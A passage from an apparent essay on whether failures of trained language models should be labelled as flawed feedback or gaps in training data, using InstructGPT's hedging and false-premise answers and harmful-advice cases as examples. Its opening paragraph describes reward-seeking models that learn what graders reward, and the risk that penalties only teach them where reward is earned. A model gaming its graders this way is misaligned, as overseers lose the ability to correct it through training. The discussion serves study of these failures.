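Reward-seeking fits the labels poorly, because a model that correctly predicts what its graders will reward can score well both with a corrected reward and with more varied training. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising such a model's misbehaviour may only change its beliefs about what earns reward in that setting. A developer could classify each incident correctly, apply the usual remedy, and still leave the model's disposition to seek reward in place.

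The labels can also be applied to InstructGPT's smaller faults. The model sometimes hedged when a question had a clear answer, and its developers suspected that this was partly because they had instructed labellers to reward humility. It also sometimes accepted false premises, as in a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating, which they attributed to a shortage of such prompts in training. The hedging looks like a flaw in the feedback and the false premises like a gap in the data. For both, the developers proposed having people search for inputs on which the model does badly and label the results. The cause still matters, because this would fix the hedging only if the labellers marked down answers that their instructions had told them to reward.

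The case for dropping the labels is therefore strongest where a failure has mixed causes and the training records are incomplete. Developers could instead record whether the feedback was right on the cases people judged, which kinds of cases were missing, and what information the model had that its graders lacked. The circling boat and the mouse that ignores the cheese would keep their labels, since nobody disputes what behavior their reward rules reward.

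The two diagnoses of the shoplifting advice call for nearly the same fix. If the labellers had rewarded such answers, OpenAI would have to change the labelling instructions and collect new comparisons on harmful requests. If the training had contained too few harmful requests, OpenAI would have to add some and, before having them labelled, decide whether a refusal should rank above a helpful answer.
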